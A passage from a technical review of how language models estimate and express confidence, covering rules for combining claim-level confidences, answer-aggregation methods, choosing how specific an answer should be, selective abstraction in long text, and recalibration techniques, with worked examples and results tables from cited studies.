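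On the questions about misconceptions, a model's answer can rest on a false premise and include several claims that all depend on it, each stated with high confidence. No rule for combining those confidences can fix this. Abbasli and colleagues found that cross-examination by another model to look for contradictions gave an ECE of 0.112 for GPT-4o on these questions. They recommend using cross-examination or outside evidence when questions may contain false premises.

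Long reasoning creates a different problem for the mean. DeepSeek-R1 writes many intermediate claims before it answers, and these can outweigh its doubt about the answer itself. Suppose nine intermediate claims each have a confidence of 0.95 and the final answer has 0.30. The rules give:

| Rule | Combined confidence |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.885 |
| Geometric mean | 0.85 |
| Minimum | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.19 |

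If the user only needs the final answer to be right, the relevant confidence is that answer's 0.30, and the intermediate claims should not raise or lower it a second time. Abbasli and colleagues suggest extracting claims only from the final answer, which removes most of the dilution.

### Combining repeated whole answers

*DirEAG* (Xu, Zhu and Gao, 2026) combines five repeated answers to the same mathematics problem. It does not split an answer into parts, so its result does not belong in a comparison of the product, minimum and mean. The method is closer to the weighted vote described earlier, but it also allows for the possibility that every answer is wrong.

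Five prompts, ranging from cautious to very confident in tone, each produce an answer and a stated confidence q. The method first adjusts q for the tone of its prompt:

adjusted confidence = σ(b + s × log(q ÷ (1 − q))),

where b is a correction for that prompt, s is shared by all five, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. Each candidate answer then collects evidence from the replies that gave it:

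evidence for an answer = starting value + Σ (prompt weight × adjusted confidence).

The null state is a further option that stands for "none of these answers is right". It has its own starting value and gains evidence from the doubt in each reply, which is 1 minus the adjusted confidence. An answer's probability is its evidence divided by the total evidence for all options. These probabilities are the means of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities that sum to 1.

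Suppose three replies give 42 with adjusted confidences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, two give 48 with 0.5 and 0.4, and every starting value and weight is 1. The evidence is 3.1 for 42, 1.9 for 48 and 3.0 for the null state, so the share for 42 is 3.1 ÷ 8, or 0.39. A simple count of replies would give 0.60. Finally, a two-parameter rescaling fitted to questions with known answers converts the winning share into a confidence.

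Xu and colleagues tested the method with three small open models on three sets of arithmetic problems. To find out what the stated confidences added, they also tested a version that only counted the answers and then applied the same final rescaling. These are the results on GSM-Hard, the hardest set:

| Model | ECE, mean confidence | ECE, counting and rescaling | ECE, full method | AUROC, counting | AUROC, full method |
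|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.133 | 0.030 | 0.056 | 0.830 | 0.844 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.174 | 0.045 | 0.039 | 0.837 | 0.851 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.285 | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.784 | 0.827 |

Counting and rescaling were enough for most of the improvement in calibration over the mean confidence. The full method had a lower ECE than counting in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and a higher ECE in the other four. The stated confidences did improve discrimination on this hard set, most clearly for Gemma.

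Someone could use this method of repeated answers to estimate confidence in each step of a problem and then multiply the estimates, although Xu and colleagues did not test that. The estimate for each later step would need to assume that the earlier steps were right.

### Weighing arguments for and against

An argumentative language model judges a claim by writing arguments for and against it and giving each a strength. In the version that Freedman and Toni tested, the model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, then an argument for and against each of those. It gives a strength to each of the six arguments and to the claim. A program works upward from the last layer, adjusting each argument's strength based on the arguments for and against it.

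*MArgE* (2025), which extends the approach to arguments from several models, describes DF-QuAD, one rule for making these adjustments. With one supporter and one attacker, it works as follows:

- If the supporter is stronger, new strength = base + (1 − base) × (support − attack).
- If the attacker is stronger, new strength = base − base × (attack − support).

If a claim has several supporters, the rule first combines their strengths as 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, and it does the same for attackers. Two supporting arguments at 0.8 therefore have a combined strength of 0.96, even if they make nearly the same point. The system classifies a claim as true if its final strength is at least 0.5.

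This procedure gives a user something specific to challenge. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) describes a true claim that the system classified as false. A user noticed a fallacy in an attacking argument and lowered that argument's strength from 0.9 to 0.5, which corrected the result. If the claim had a base strength of 0.5 and a supporting argument with a strength of 0.7, the same change would raise the claim's final strength from 0.4 to 0.6.

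The arguments do not all have to be true, so the bounds on the product do not apply to them. The final strength is also not automatically a probability. The 2024 study found that the method was about as accurate at verifying claims as leading prompting methods, but accuracy depends only on whether the strength is above or below 0.5. A final strength of 0.8 would need to be checked against known answers before it could be treated as an 80% chance. Freedman and Toni also found no overall gain in monotonicity over direct ratings.

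### Choosing between a combined and a direct estimate

When the user needs only one confidence score, asking about the whole answer is a sensible starting point. It takes one request, can't omit a part, and matched the trained product in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Rating the parts separately is more attractive when there is evidence to check for each one or when the user needs to know where an error might be.

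Collecting both the confidence in each claim and a direct confidence in the whole is often useful, because the bounds then provide a coherence test that does not assume independence. For five claims at 0.9, the bounds are 0.5 and 0.9, so a direct confidence of 0.95 that all five are true is too high, and 0.40 is too low. A direct confidence of 0.75 is coherent and suggests that the model's confidence reflects a tendency for errors to occur together. The prompt must ask whether all five claims are true, because a general question about the answer might allow for minor mistakes.

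If the direct confidence falls within the bounds but differs from the product, a tester can use questions with known answers to check which is closer to the observed accuracy. The tester should mark the whole answer by the standard that the estimate is meant to predict, whether that is every claim being right, the final answer being right, or a certain share of claims being right. If neither estimate is calibrated, the tester can use the same questions to rescale either one. The product may need separate corrections for short and long answers, because small errors in each confidence and any dependence between parts that the product ignores have a larger effect when there are more parts.

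## Choosing how specific an answer should be

A model might give a confidence of 0.60 to a particular day and 0.95 to the year. The day tells the user more, but by the model's own estimate it is eight times as likely to be wrong. Which answer is better also depends on how much the extra detail is worth and how much harm an error would do.

### The expected score of each level

Ellinger and Groh score answers with a utility that takes both into account. They use it only to evaluate models, but it also works as a decision rule if the model's confidence stands in for the unknown result. A wrong answer scores −1 at any level and "I don't know" scores 0. A right answer scores more the further it narrows down the possibilities:

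score if right = log(starting range ÷ remaining range) ÷ log(starting range ÷ finest range).

For dates, the starting range is 1,000 years and the finest range is one day. Naming the year narrows the range from 1,000 years to one, so it scores log(1,000) ÷ log(365,000), or 0.54. A month scores 0.73, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. For places, the starting range is the 1,092 cities in the dataset. Naming the country typically leaves about 32 of them, for a score of about 0.5.

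The expected score of an answer is then

expected score = confidence × score if right − (1 − confidence).

| Answer | Confidence | Score if right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Year | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Decade | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| "I don't know" | – | – | 0 |

The year is the best answer here. The decade is slightly more likely to be correct, but not by enough to make up for the lost detail.

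Overconfidence about the day can make the rule select the day when the year would score better on average. Suppose the model gets the day right on 60% of such questions but states a confidence of 0.80. The day's expected score then appears to be 0.60, so the rule selects it over the year, whose expected score is 0.46. The day's true expected score is 0.20, so the user loses an average of 0.26 per question relative to the year. The rule selects the day whenever the stated confidence in it exceeds 0.73.

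Errors in the confidence stated for the year matter just as much. If the model correctly states 0.60 for the day but states only 0.75 for the year, which it gets right 95% of the time, the year appears to be worth 0.15. The rule then selects the day again.

Choosing the level with the highest expected score is useless when confidence is saturated. If a model states 0.95 at every level, the finest level always has the highest expected score, so the model always gives the day. A least-squares repair has a similar side effect. When a finer answer has higher confidence than the coarser answer containing it, the repair makes the two equal, and the rule then picks the finer one. This is another reason to recalibrate each level first.

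How much to penalise an error is a judgement about the user's situation. With the same three confidences, the day is the best answer if the penalty is below about 0.25, the year if it is between 0.25 and 3.9, and the decade if it is higher. Someone guessing in a quiz and someone writing an obituary could reasonably want different answers from the same model.

Vague answers also need more confidence to be worth giving. With an error cost of 1, giving the day is better than saying "I don't know" if confidence in the day exceeds 0.50. The minimum is 0.65 for a year, 0.74 for a decade and 0.85 for a century. But the utility assumes that detail has the same value for everyone. A user who only needs to know the century gains nothing more from the day, and would need different scores.

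### GRANOLA QA and response aggregation

The practice of accepting answers at several levels dates from *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, the 2024 paper by Yona, Aharoni and Geva that contains the ladder for *The Golden Gate*. Question sets usually list a correct answer at only one level, so a grader may reject a vaguer answer that is also true. In the paper's alternative, GRANOLA QA, an answer can match any level of the ladder, and more specific matches earn more credit. Errors and abstentions both earn zero, so a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining. Ellinger and Groh therefore added a penalty for wrong answers.

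Yona and colleagues also proposed a way to produce suitably specific answers, called decoding with response aggregation (DRAG). The model answers a question several times. It is then given its answers and told to replace them with the most specific answer consistent with all of them, or with "IDK" if they have nothing meaningful in common. In one of the prompt's examples, the birthplaces Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin become "Germany".

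DRAG relies on agreement between sampled answers, not on a confidence stated by the model. Its weakness is that the result must fit every sample. Suppose nineteen of twenty answers give 1879 as Einstein's birth year and one gives 1880. The two years fall in different decades, so the narrowest period that contains all twenty answers is the nineteenth century. One stray answer lowers the score of a correct answer from 0.54 to 0.18.

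### Conformal linguistic calibration

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, choose the level from a target error rate instead of a utility. Their method also uses sampled agreement, and it can produce vaguer answers that do not belong to any fixed ladder:

1. The model answers a question 100 times.
2. A second language model lists the distinct answers, and a program counts how many replies match each one.
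3. Starting with the most common answer, the second model adds the answers closest to it in meaning, which produces a series of larger and larger sets.
4. For each set, the second model writes a claim that covers the answers inside it and excludes the rest.
5. A program uses questions with known answers to decide how many of the 100 replies a claim has to cover.

In the third step, closeness to the most common answer matters more than frequency. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 appears more often. A set of neighbouring years is easier to describe in one vaguer claim than a set with gaps.

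In the fourth step, the prompt presents the answers as the beliefs of someone who makes mistakes. Without this framing, the writing model often left out answers it classed as false, so its claim no longer reflected the first model's answers. For the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman, the claims become less specific, going from Kyiv to a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, and then to a major cultural centre anywhere in Ukraine.

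The fifth step provides the guarantee. For each possible threshold, the program tests whether the error rate on the known questions is low enough to rule out a long-run rate above the limit. The result has the form

P(average error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α.

The outer probability refers to the random choice of calibration questions. With ε = 0.20 and α = 0.10, at least 90% of such choices would produce a threshold that keeps the error rate at or below 20% on new questions of the same kind.

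This guarantee covers the average over questions, so it does not mean that each answer has an 80% chance of being right. If 80% of the questions are easy and 20% are hard, error rates of 10% on the easy ones and 60% on the hard ones give an overall error rate of exactly 20%, which satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee no longer holds if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the calibration set.

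Jiang and colleagues sampled answers from Llama 3 8B and had GPT-4o write the vaguer claims. They tested the method on SimpleQA and on 4,289 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. On both, accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer, and accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range. On SimpleQA it was close to the bottom of that range, so the method did not make answers much vaguer than the target required. They report that the method was more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, but the grading accepted answers less specific than the reference, so the compared answers were not equally detailed.

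Prompting Llama to make a claim less specific worked badly, because the model tended to replace a name with "someone" whatever level of certainty the prompt requested. The researchers therefore used their rewritten claims to train the same model to rewrite claims, and tested it on biographies, which were not in its training data. The trained versions followed the requested level of certainty more closely than the original model did.

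The examples also show the limits of targeting only truth. At the level "somewhat confident", the trained rewriter reduced the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994 to the year 1994. At "confident", it wrote that he was born on a day that is not a common birthdate. Such a statement may be accurate, and would then count as a success under the guarantee, but it tells the user almost nothing and would earn little or no utility.

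### Training a model to choose the level

DRAG and conformal linguistic calibration need many replies to each question. Ellinger and Groh instead use repeated replies only in training, so that the model can later choose a level in a single reply. They collected the birth and death dates and places of 1,640 well-known people and prepared the training examples as follows:

1. The model answers each question 20 times.
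2. A program finds the finest date or place that at least 16 of the answers share.
3. The model's own replies, rewritten to give that shared value, become the training examples. If no value reaches 16, the example is "I don't know".

The shared value doesn't have to be correct, because the aim is to teach the model to express what it already says consistently. The smallest model did not improve when trained on its own ordinary replies, rewritten at the same level of specificity, so the gain did not come from extra training alone.

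A small second set of training examples came from GRANOLA QA. For each question, the researchers kept the most specific correct answer that had a higher token probability under the model than any of 20 wrong ones. This set carried only 5% of the training weight, so the method relies mainly on sampled agreement. It does not use verbalised confidence.

With a threshold of 16 out of 20, the mix of examples differed greatly between models. The smallest, LFM2.5-1.2B, got 89 examples with a day, 728 with a century and 748 with "I don't know". Gemma 4 31B got 1,318 with a day, 53 with a century and 105 with "I don't know".

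A fixed threshold is simpler than the expected score but can choose a different level. If 15 of 20 answers agree on the day and 16 agree on the year, the threshold selects the year, even though the day has the higher expected score (0.50 against 0.23, assuming that agreement equals accuracy). This is because the threshold selects the most specific answer that is likely enough to be correct, regardless of how little the vaguer answer improves accuracy.

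The table compares the average utility of each model's ordinary answers, DRAG with 20 samples, the best fixed level and the trained model. The best fixed level method takes every answer more detailed than a set level and makes it only as specific as that level. The researchers chose the level after seeing the test results, which makes this a demanding comparison. For dates, the level was the century for LFM and the year for the other models. For places, it was the city for Gemma and the country for the other models.

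| Model and questions | Ordinary answers | DRAG | Best fixed level | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B, dates | −0.74 | −0.36 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B, dates | −0.24 | −0.33 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, dates | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B, dates | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B, places | −0.34 | −0.35 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| Ministral 3 3B, places | −0.12 | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
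| Qwen3.5-9B, places | −0.19 | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B, places | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Training gave better results than ordinary answers for every model on both dates and places, except for Gemma on places. The three smaller models also scored at least slightly above the best fixed level on both kinds of question, but only three of those six gains have confidence intervals that exclude zero: Ministral on dates, and LFM and Qwen on places. For Gemma on dates, always giving the year was clearly better than using the trained model.

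Always answering at a fixed level of detail works well, which shows how often models give too much detail. Cutting Ministral's dates down to the year raised its accuracy from 38% to 75%, because many of its wrong dates had the right year. This improvement didn't require measuring confidence.

Agreement between samples does not reveal mistakes that a model makes consistently. Gemma gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey in all 20 samples, and the trained model repeated it, although he was born in 1893. The trained model did better on David Lean's date of death. Gemma's ordinary answer was 20 April 1991, while the trained model answered April 1991, which is correct because he died on the 16th.

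The benefits of training also depend on the penalty for errors. If a wrong answer scores 0 instead of −1, training lowers average utility on places for all four models, and on dates for Qwen. Qwen's average utility on places falls from 0.40 to 0.30 without the penalty, but rises from −0.19 to 0.12 with it. A user who doesn't mind wrong guesses would be better off with Qwen's ordinary answers.

Prompting alone can sometimes work as well as training. The researchers also asked the untrained models to answer at a level of detail they were confident about, to broaden the answer if they were unsure, and otherwise to say "I don't know". The prompt did not ask for a numerical confidence. For Gemma's answers about places, this gave a utility of 0.33, the best of any method. For the smaller models, it made little difference or made the result worse.

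Ellinger and Groh tested whether the behaviour carried over to other relations in GRANOLA QA, to SimpleQA and to TruthfulQA. On all three sets, every trained model gave a vaguer answer than its untrained version more often when token probability was low than when it was high. The odds of a vaguer answer at low token probability ranged from 1.3 times those at high probability, for LFM on SimpleQA, to 11 times, for Qwen on GRANOLA QA.

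It is less certain whether the new answers were better. In a ranking that puts correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above errors, the trained versions of the three smaller models won more often than they lost on GRANOLA QA. Gemma's trained version lost more often than it won, mostly because it replaced abstentions with wrong answers. Generic answers such as "written by an author" beat every model under this ranking because they are never wrong. Any measure that puts correctness first will favour empty answers unless it also rewards informative ones.

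### Selective abstraction in long text

A biography may contain fifty claims, and one level of detail will not suit all of them. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, propose selective abstraction, which makes doubtful claims vaguer and leaves the others alone. Unlike the methods for short answers, their main version relies on verbalised confidence. The same model carries out every step except the selection:

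1. It writes the text.
2. It splits the text into atomic claims.
3. It receives the whole list of claims and states a confidence from 0 to 100 in each, with a short reason.
4. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions, changing one detail at a time. "Born in Warsaw, Poland" becomes "born in Poland" and then "born in Europe".
5. It states a confidence in each version.
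6. For each claim, the most specific version whose confidence exceeds the threshold is kept. If none does, the claim is dropped.
7. It combines the remaining claims into a fluent text.

With the confidences from the earlier example, a threshold of 0.90 would select the year and a threshold of 0.97 the decade. Unlike the expected score, the threshold does not account for how much information is lost at each step.

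According to Ellinger and Groh, *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang and colleagues, 2026) also splits a response into claims and replaces poorly supported ones with vaguer versions. They describe the method in one sentence and don't name the measure of confidence it uses.

The order of the confidences in step 5 is partly a product of the prompt. The model rates all versions of a claim in one prompt, which also contains the confidence it gave to the original. Its instructions are to start from that number and to give more general statements higher confidence.

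Goren and colleagues argue that this choice keeps the ratings of related versions consistent, which is necessary for applying a threshold. That is reasonable for producing text, but testing coherence would require ratings from separate conversations. The links between the versions appear sound. The researchers checked 582 steps by hand, and in 96.2% the new version was vaguer than the previous one and followed from it.

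### Measuring what the edited text retains

Deleting everything would remove all errors, so the evaluation also has to measure lost information. Goren and colleagues define the information in a claim by how few things it could be true of:

information = 1 − log(number of matching entities) ÷ log(number of entities of that type).

A claim about a person carries more information when it matches fewer people. Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London, so "born in London" has an information score of 1 − log(20,313) ÷ log(12,352,844), or 0.39. "Born in England" matches 135,340 people and scores 0.28, while "is a person" matches everyone and scores 0. Coverage is the share of information that an edited text retains, calculated by dividing the total score of its claims by the total for the original.

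Goren and colleagues' scale is essentially the same as Ellinger and Groh's. If the finest range counts as one possibility, Ellinger and Groh's score for a right answer reduces to 1 − log(remaining possibilities) ÷ log(all possibilities). They score whole answers at fixed levels of specificity, whereas Goren and colleagues score any claim whose remaining possibilities can be counted with a database query.

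The counts are rough because Wikidata is incomplete. Goren and colleagues compared 500 of these values with values from an AI agent that could search the web. About half of the pairs were within 0.05 of each other, and the average difference was 0.135. The measure is more reliable for averages over many claims than for a single claim.

Risk is the share of the text's claims that are unsupported. Another AI agent searches Wikipedia and marks a claim as unsupported if it finds contrary evidence or no evidence, so a true claim that it can't find evidence for counts as an error. When the researchers checked 500 of the agent's decisions by hand, 92% of the claims it had marked as supported were correct, and it had recognised 90% of the correct claims.

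Raising the threshold lowers both risk and coverage. In a biography of the film director George Cukor written by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, 70% of the original claims lacked support. A threshold of 75 reduced this risk to 38% and kept 68% of the information. A threshold of 98 reduced risk to 17% and coverage to 18%. At 98, an exact date of birth had become "the 1890s", and the description of the end of his life had become "Cukor was an older adult".

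### How much it gains over deleting claims

A graph of risk against coverage shows the trade-off for every threshold at once. The area under this curve (AURC) summarises it, and a smaller area is better. Goren and colleagues compared selective abstraction with a method that simply deletes every claim below the threshold. They used 183 requests for biographies from FactScore and 76 questions on 38 subjects from LongFact. The areas, multiplied by 100, were:

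| Model | Biographies, deletion | Biographies, abstraction | Reduction | LongFact, deletion | LongFact, abstraction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.64 | 7.49 | 35.61% | 13.99 | 12.50 | 10.65% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.43 | 44.56 | 26.26% | 36.42 | 28.99 | 20.40% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.96 | 59.03 | 16.81% | 32.38 | 27.86 | 13.95% |
| Qwen3-30B | 46.99 | 40.31 | 14.22% | 15.79 | 14.02 | 11.25% |
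| Qwen3-4B | 45.90 | 41.09 | 10.47% | 30.27 | 27.26 | 9.93% |

The abstract reports a gain of 35.61%, which is the largest of the ten. The averages are 20.68% for biographies and 13.24% for LongFact. Because the two areas span the same range of coverage, a reduction of 35.61% means that average risk over that range was 35.61% lower, not that the edited texts contained 35.61% fewer errors than the originals.

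Much of the gain comes from rewriting claims instead of deleting them, and less from the ordered series of versions. In the comparison method, the model received one doubtful claim with its confidence and could rewrite it freely. Relative to this free rewriting, selective abstraction reduced the area by only 7.13% on biographies and 8.28% on LongFact. On gpt-oss-120b's biographies, free rewriting was very slightly better.

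Users can control risk and coverage by having a program compare each claim's stated confidence with a threshold, but putting the threshold in the prompt did not work as a substitute. When the researchers told two models to include only information they were at least 10%, 50% or 90% confident about, the texts had similar risk and coverage at all three settings.

Stated confidence was also the best measure for identifying which claims needed editing, at least in gpt-oss-120b's biographies. Its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.69 for the best measure based on token probability and 0.35 for P(True), which was worse than guessing. In the tests on short answers, token probability usually did better. The difference may be due to the atomic claims not being the model's original words. The researchers had to feed the reworded claims back into the model to get token probabilities, which may partly have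 reflected the wording. They did not test sampled agreement, because they wanted a confidence measure that needs only one text.

The AUROC was also 0.74 over all the original claims and vaguer versions together, so the ratings of the versions are informative despite the prompted order. But that figure pools all levels, so it doesn't show whether confidence rises by the right amount from one level to the next, and that rise determines where the editing stops.

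### Setting a threshold for a target error rate

Goren and colleagues also describe how to choose the threshold when a user wants, for example, at most 10% of claims to be wrong. The method needs a set of texts whose claims and vaguer versions someone has already checked. For each claim, a program finds the lowest threshold that produces a correct version, called the critical threshold.

A claim that was correct as first stated has a critical threshold of 0. If a claim has the wrong day but the right year, with confidences of 0.60 for the day and 0.95 for the year, its critical threshold is 0.60, the lowest threshold that removes the day. The program sorts the critical thresholds of all n claims from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − target error rate), rounded up. With 99 claims and a target error rate of 10%, that is the 90th lowest.

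Confident errors do a lot of harm in this procedure because they raise the threshold for every claim. If more than 10% of the claims are wrong in every useful version and have a confidence of 0.99, the chosen threshold will be at least 0.99. The procedure will then also remove or weaken many correct claims that the model rated at 0.95.

Under the guarantee, the error rate will probably be within a small margin of the target, and the margin shrinks as the number of calibration claims grows. The guarantee assumes that the claims are exchangeable, meaning that a new claim is like a random draw from the same pool. Claims from one biography fit that assumption less well, because their errors tend to occur together. Five hundred claims about ten people therefore provide less evidence than 500 claims about 500 people, and the real margin may be wider than the calculated one.

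In tests that used 30% of the prompts for calibration, the average error rate was close to the target, with some variation between runs. When thresholds chosen on LongFact were applied to biographies, the error rate matched the target less closely but still broadly followed it. Like conformal linguistic calibration, this method controls the average error rate, not the chance that a given claim is right.

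### When the vaguer text is less useful

With gpt-oss-120b on a single graphics processor, the extra steps in selective abstraction raised the average time for a biography from 109 to 281 seconds. In a check of 500 texts, language models judged that the final rewriting step had fully preserved 95.6% of the selected claims, omitted about 2% and distorted 0.2%.

A lower error rate doesn't always make a text more useful. Goren and colleagues showed three GPT-5.6 Sol judges 100 pairs of original and edited texts, without saying which was which, and asked which text would be more useful to the person who asked the question. The majority of judges preferred the edited text in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. One person judged 30 of the pairs and agreed with the majority in 25.

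GPT-5.2, the model with the largest gain in AURC, showed the opposite result. The judges preferred its original text in 12 of 20 pairs and the edited text in three. Often the two versions were about equally correct, and the original had more detail. GPT-5.2 already had by far the lowest risk on biographies, so a large relative reduction in risk removed few errors, while editing still removed detail. Twenty pairs are a small sample, but they suggest that users of an already accurate model should apply a low threshold, or keep the original text unless an error would be serious.

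## Testing the estimate and showing it to users

A multi-level estimate can look sensible on the questions someone used to build it and still fail on others. It needs tests on fresh questions, in an order that allows for the damage one correction can do to another property:

1. Set aside questions with known answers before choosing prompts or combination rules.
2. Measure calibration and discrimination separately at every level.
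3. Recalibrate the number that the user will see or act on.
4. Check coherence again.
5. Reword the request and see how far the numbers move.
6. Compare the estimate with one direct question about the whole answer and with sampled agreement, allowing each the same amount of computation.
7. Repeat the tests on a new subject.

### Measuring each level on held-out questions

All claims about one person should be on the same side of the split, because a model that confuses two people may get both the day and the year of birth wrong. The held-out set also has to be large enough. If a bin holds 20 answers and the true accuracy is 70%, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.08 between confidence and measured accuracy, even for a perfectly calibrated model. A set of 200 questions can reveal an ECE of 0.30 but can't reliably distinguish 0.03 from 0.06.

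Pooling the levels makes both measures misleading. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of days and years as answers, states a confidence of 0.80 in each, and gets 65% of the days and 95% of the years right. Overall, 80% of its answers are right, so the pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, although its confidence is off by 0.15 at each level.

Pooling answers across levels can also make discrimination look better than it is within each level. If the model states a confidence of 0.60 for each of 100 days and gets 60 right, and states 0.95 for each of 100 years and gets 95 right, the AUROC is 0.5 at each level but 0.75 for the pooled answers. The higher pooled figure reflects only that years are easier than days.

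### Recalibrating where the number will be used

Recalibration replaces a stated confidence c with a value based on how often such answers are right. There are three common methods:

- Temperature scaling: new confidence = σ(logit(c) ÷ T).
- Platt scaling: new confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b).
- Isotonic regression: the best-fitting step function that never falls as c rises.

Here logit(c) is the log-odds of c, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. A program fits T, a and b using questions with known answers. It must first lower any stated confidence of 100% slightly, because the log-odds of 1 are infinite.

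Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, compared the three methods on eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions on school science and common misconceptions. Shen used 200 questions from each set to fit the corrections and the rest to test them. Five of the 22 combinations were:

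| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | ECE, isotonic | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, science | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.579 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, misconceptions | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.655 |
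| Gemma 3 12B, misconceptions | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.028 | 0.640 |

Temperature scaling fails on Gemma 3 1B because it can't move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, and the model is right only a quarter of the time. Platt scaling can, because its intercept b shifts every answer's log-odds. But the AUROC is 0.516, barely above chance, so Platt scaling can do little more than set every confidence close to the model's average accuracy.

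Temperature scaling never changes the AUROC because it keeps the answers in the same order. The same is true of Platt scaling when a is positive. But isotonic regression creates ties, and in Shen's tests it reduced about 20 distinct confidences to five on average. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) adds that isotonic regression has no built-in protection against tiny groups. If a model gives only three years a confidence of 99% and all three are right, isotonic regression turns 99% into 100%.

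It may be best not to recalibrate a level that is already well calibrated. Platt scaling lowered ECE in 21 of Shen's 22 combinations, and the exception was Qwen2.5-14B on science, where ECE started at 0.023. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for isotonic regression, although the paper's target is a model's expected success rate on a question rather than the correctness of one answer. Across three models and seven datasets, isotonic regression lowered the ECE of verbalised confidence in 19 of 21 cases, and in the other two the ECE was already below 0.015.

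If an interface shows one confidence score for a whole biography, the tester should recalibrate that score directly. Recalibrating the confidence in each claim isn't enough, because errors in different claims can occur together.

### Two calibrated levels that contradict each other

Recalibrating one level preserves the order of answers within it but not the order between levels. Suppose a model states confidences in the day and year of birth of 200 people, who fall into two groups:

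| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Stated confidence in day | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Stated confidence in year | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Days right | 40 | 80 |
| Years right | 50 | 95 |
| Recalibrated day | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Recalibrated year | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The stated confidences are coherent because confidence in the day is never higher than confidence in the year. Of the 200 days, 120 are correct, so recalibration changes every 0.80 to 0.60. For the years, it changes 0.85 to 0.50 and leaves 0.95 unchanged. The ECE is now zero at both levels, but for every person in Group A, the corrected confidence is 0.60 for the exact day and only 0.50 for the year that contains it.

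A least-squares repair would set both confidences in Group A to 0.55. This removes the contradiction but leaves the confidence in the day far too high, since only 40% of those days are right. A better correction uses the product rule to estimate the confidence in the day from the confidence in the year. Of the 145 people for whom the model gets the year right, it also gets the day right for 120, or 83%. Multiplying each year's confidence by 0.83 gives about 0.41 for the day in Group A and 0.79 in Group B, close to the true shares of 0.40 and 0.80. The confidence in the day can't exceed the confidence in the year, because the multiplier is at most 1. The AUROC for days also rises from 0.50 to 0.71. The method relies on the 83% being similar in both groups, which the tester should check on held-out questions.

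Recalibration can break the negation rule as well. If a model gives 0.80 to a claim and 0.20 to its negation, Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −0.5 turns them into 0.71 and 0.13, which total 0.84. Temperature scaling keeps the total at 1. With Platt scaling, a program can keep the total at 1 by rescaling only the claim's confidence and subtracting the result from 1 to get the negation's.

### Rewording the prompt and changing the answer

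A confidence can pass all these tests and still depend on the exact wording of the request. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured three properties that need no answer key:

- Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence in an answer across prompts that mean the same thing.
- Stability is 1 minus the average standard deviation across answers that mean the same thing.
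- Sensitivity compares the confidences in a model's most common and least common answers. It is the average gap between the two, less the average gap among replies that give the most common answer, ignoring the sign.

They tested nine models, from GPT-4o to a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, on 1,000 questions from each of four factual sets. GPT-4o judged which answers were equivalent. Verbalised confidence competed with token probability, the same probability after Platt scaling, P(True), and a separate classifier trained to predict whether an answer is right. The averages were:

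| Measure | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.904 | 0.993 | 0.065 | 0.382 | 0.629 |
| Token probability | 0.916 | 0.973 | 0.194 | 0.287 | 0.729 |
| Token probability, Platt-scaled | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.045 | 0.239 | 0.766 |
| P(True) | 0.939 | 0.985 | 0.229 | 0.276 | 0.774 |
| Trained classifier | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.072 | 0.211 | 0.754 |
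| Random numbers | 0.728 | 0.754 | 0.091 | 0.337 | 0.489 |

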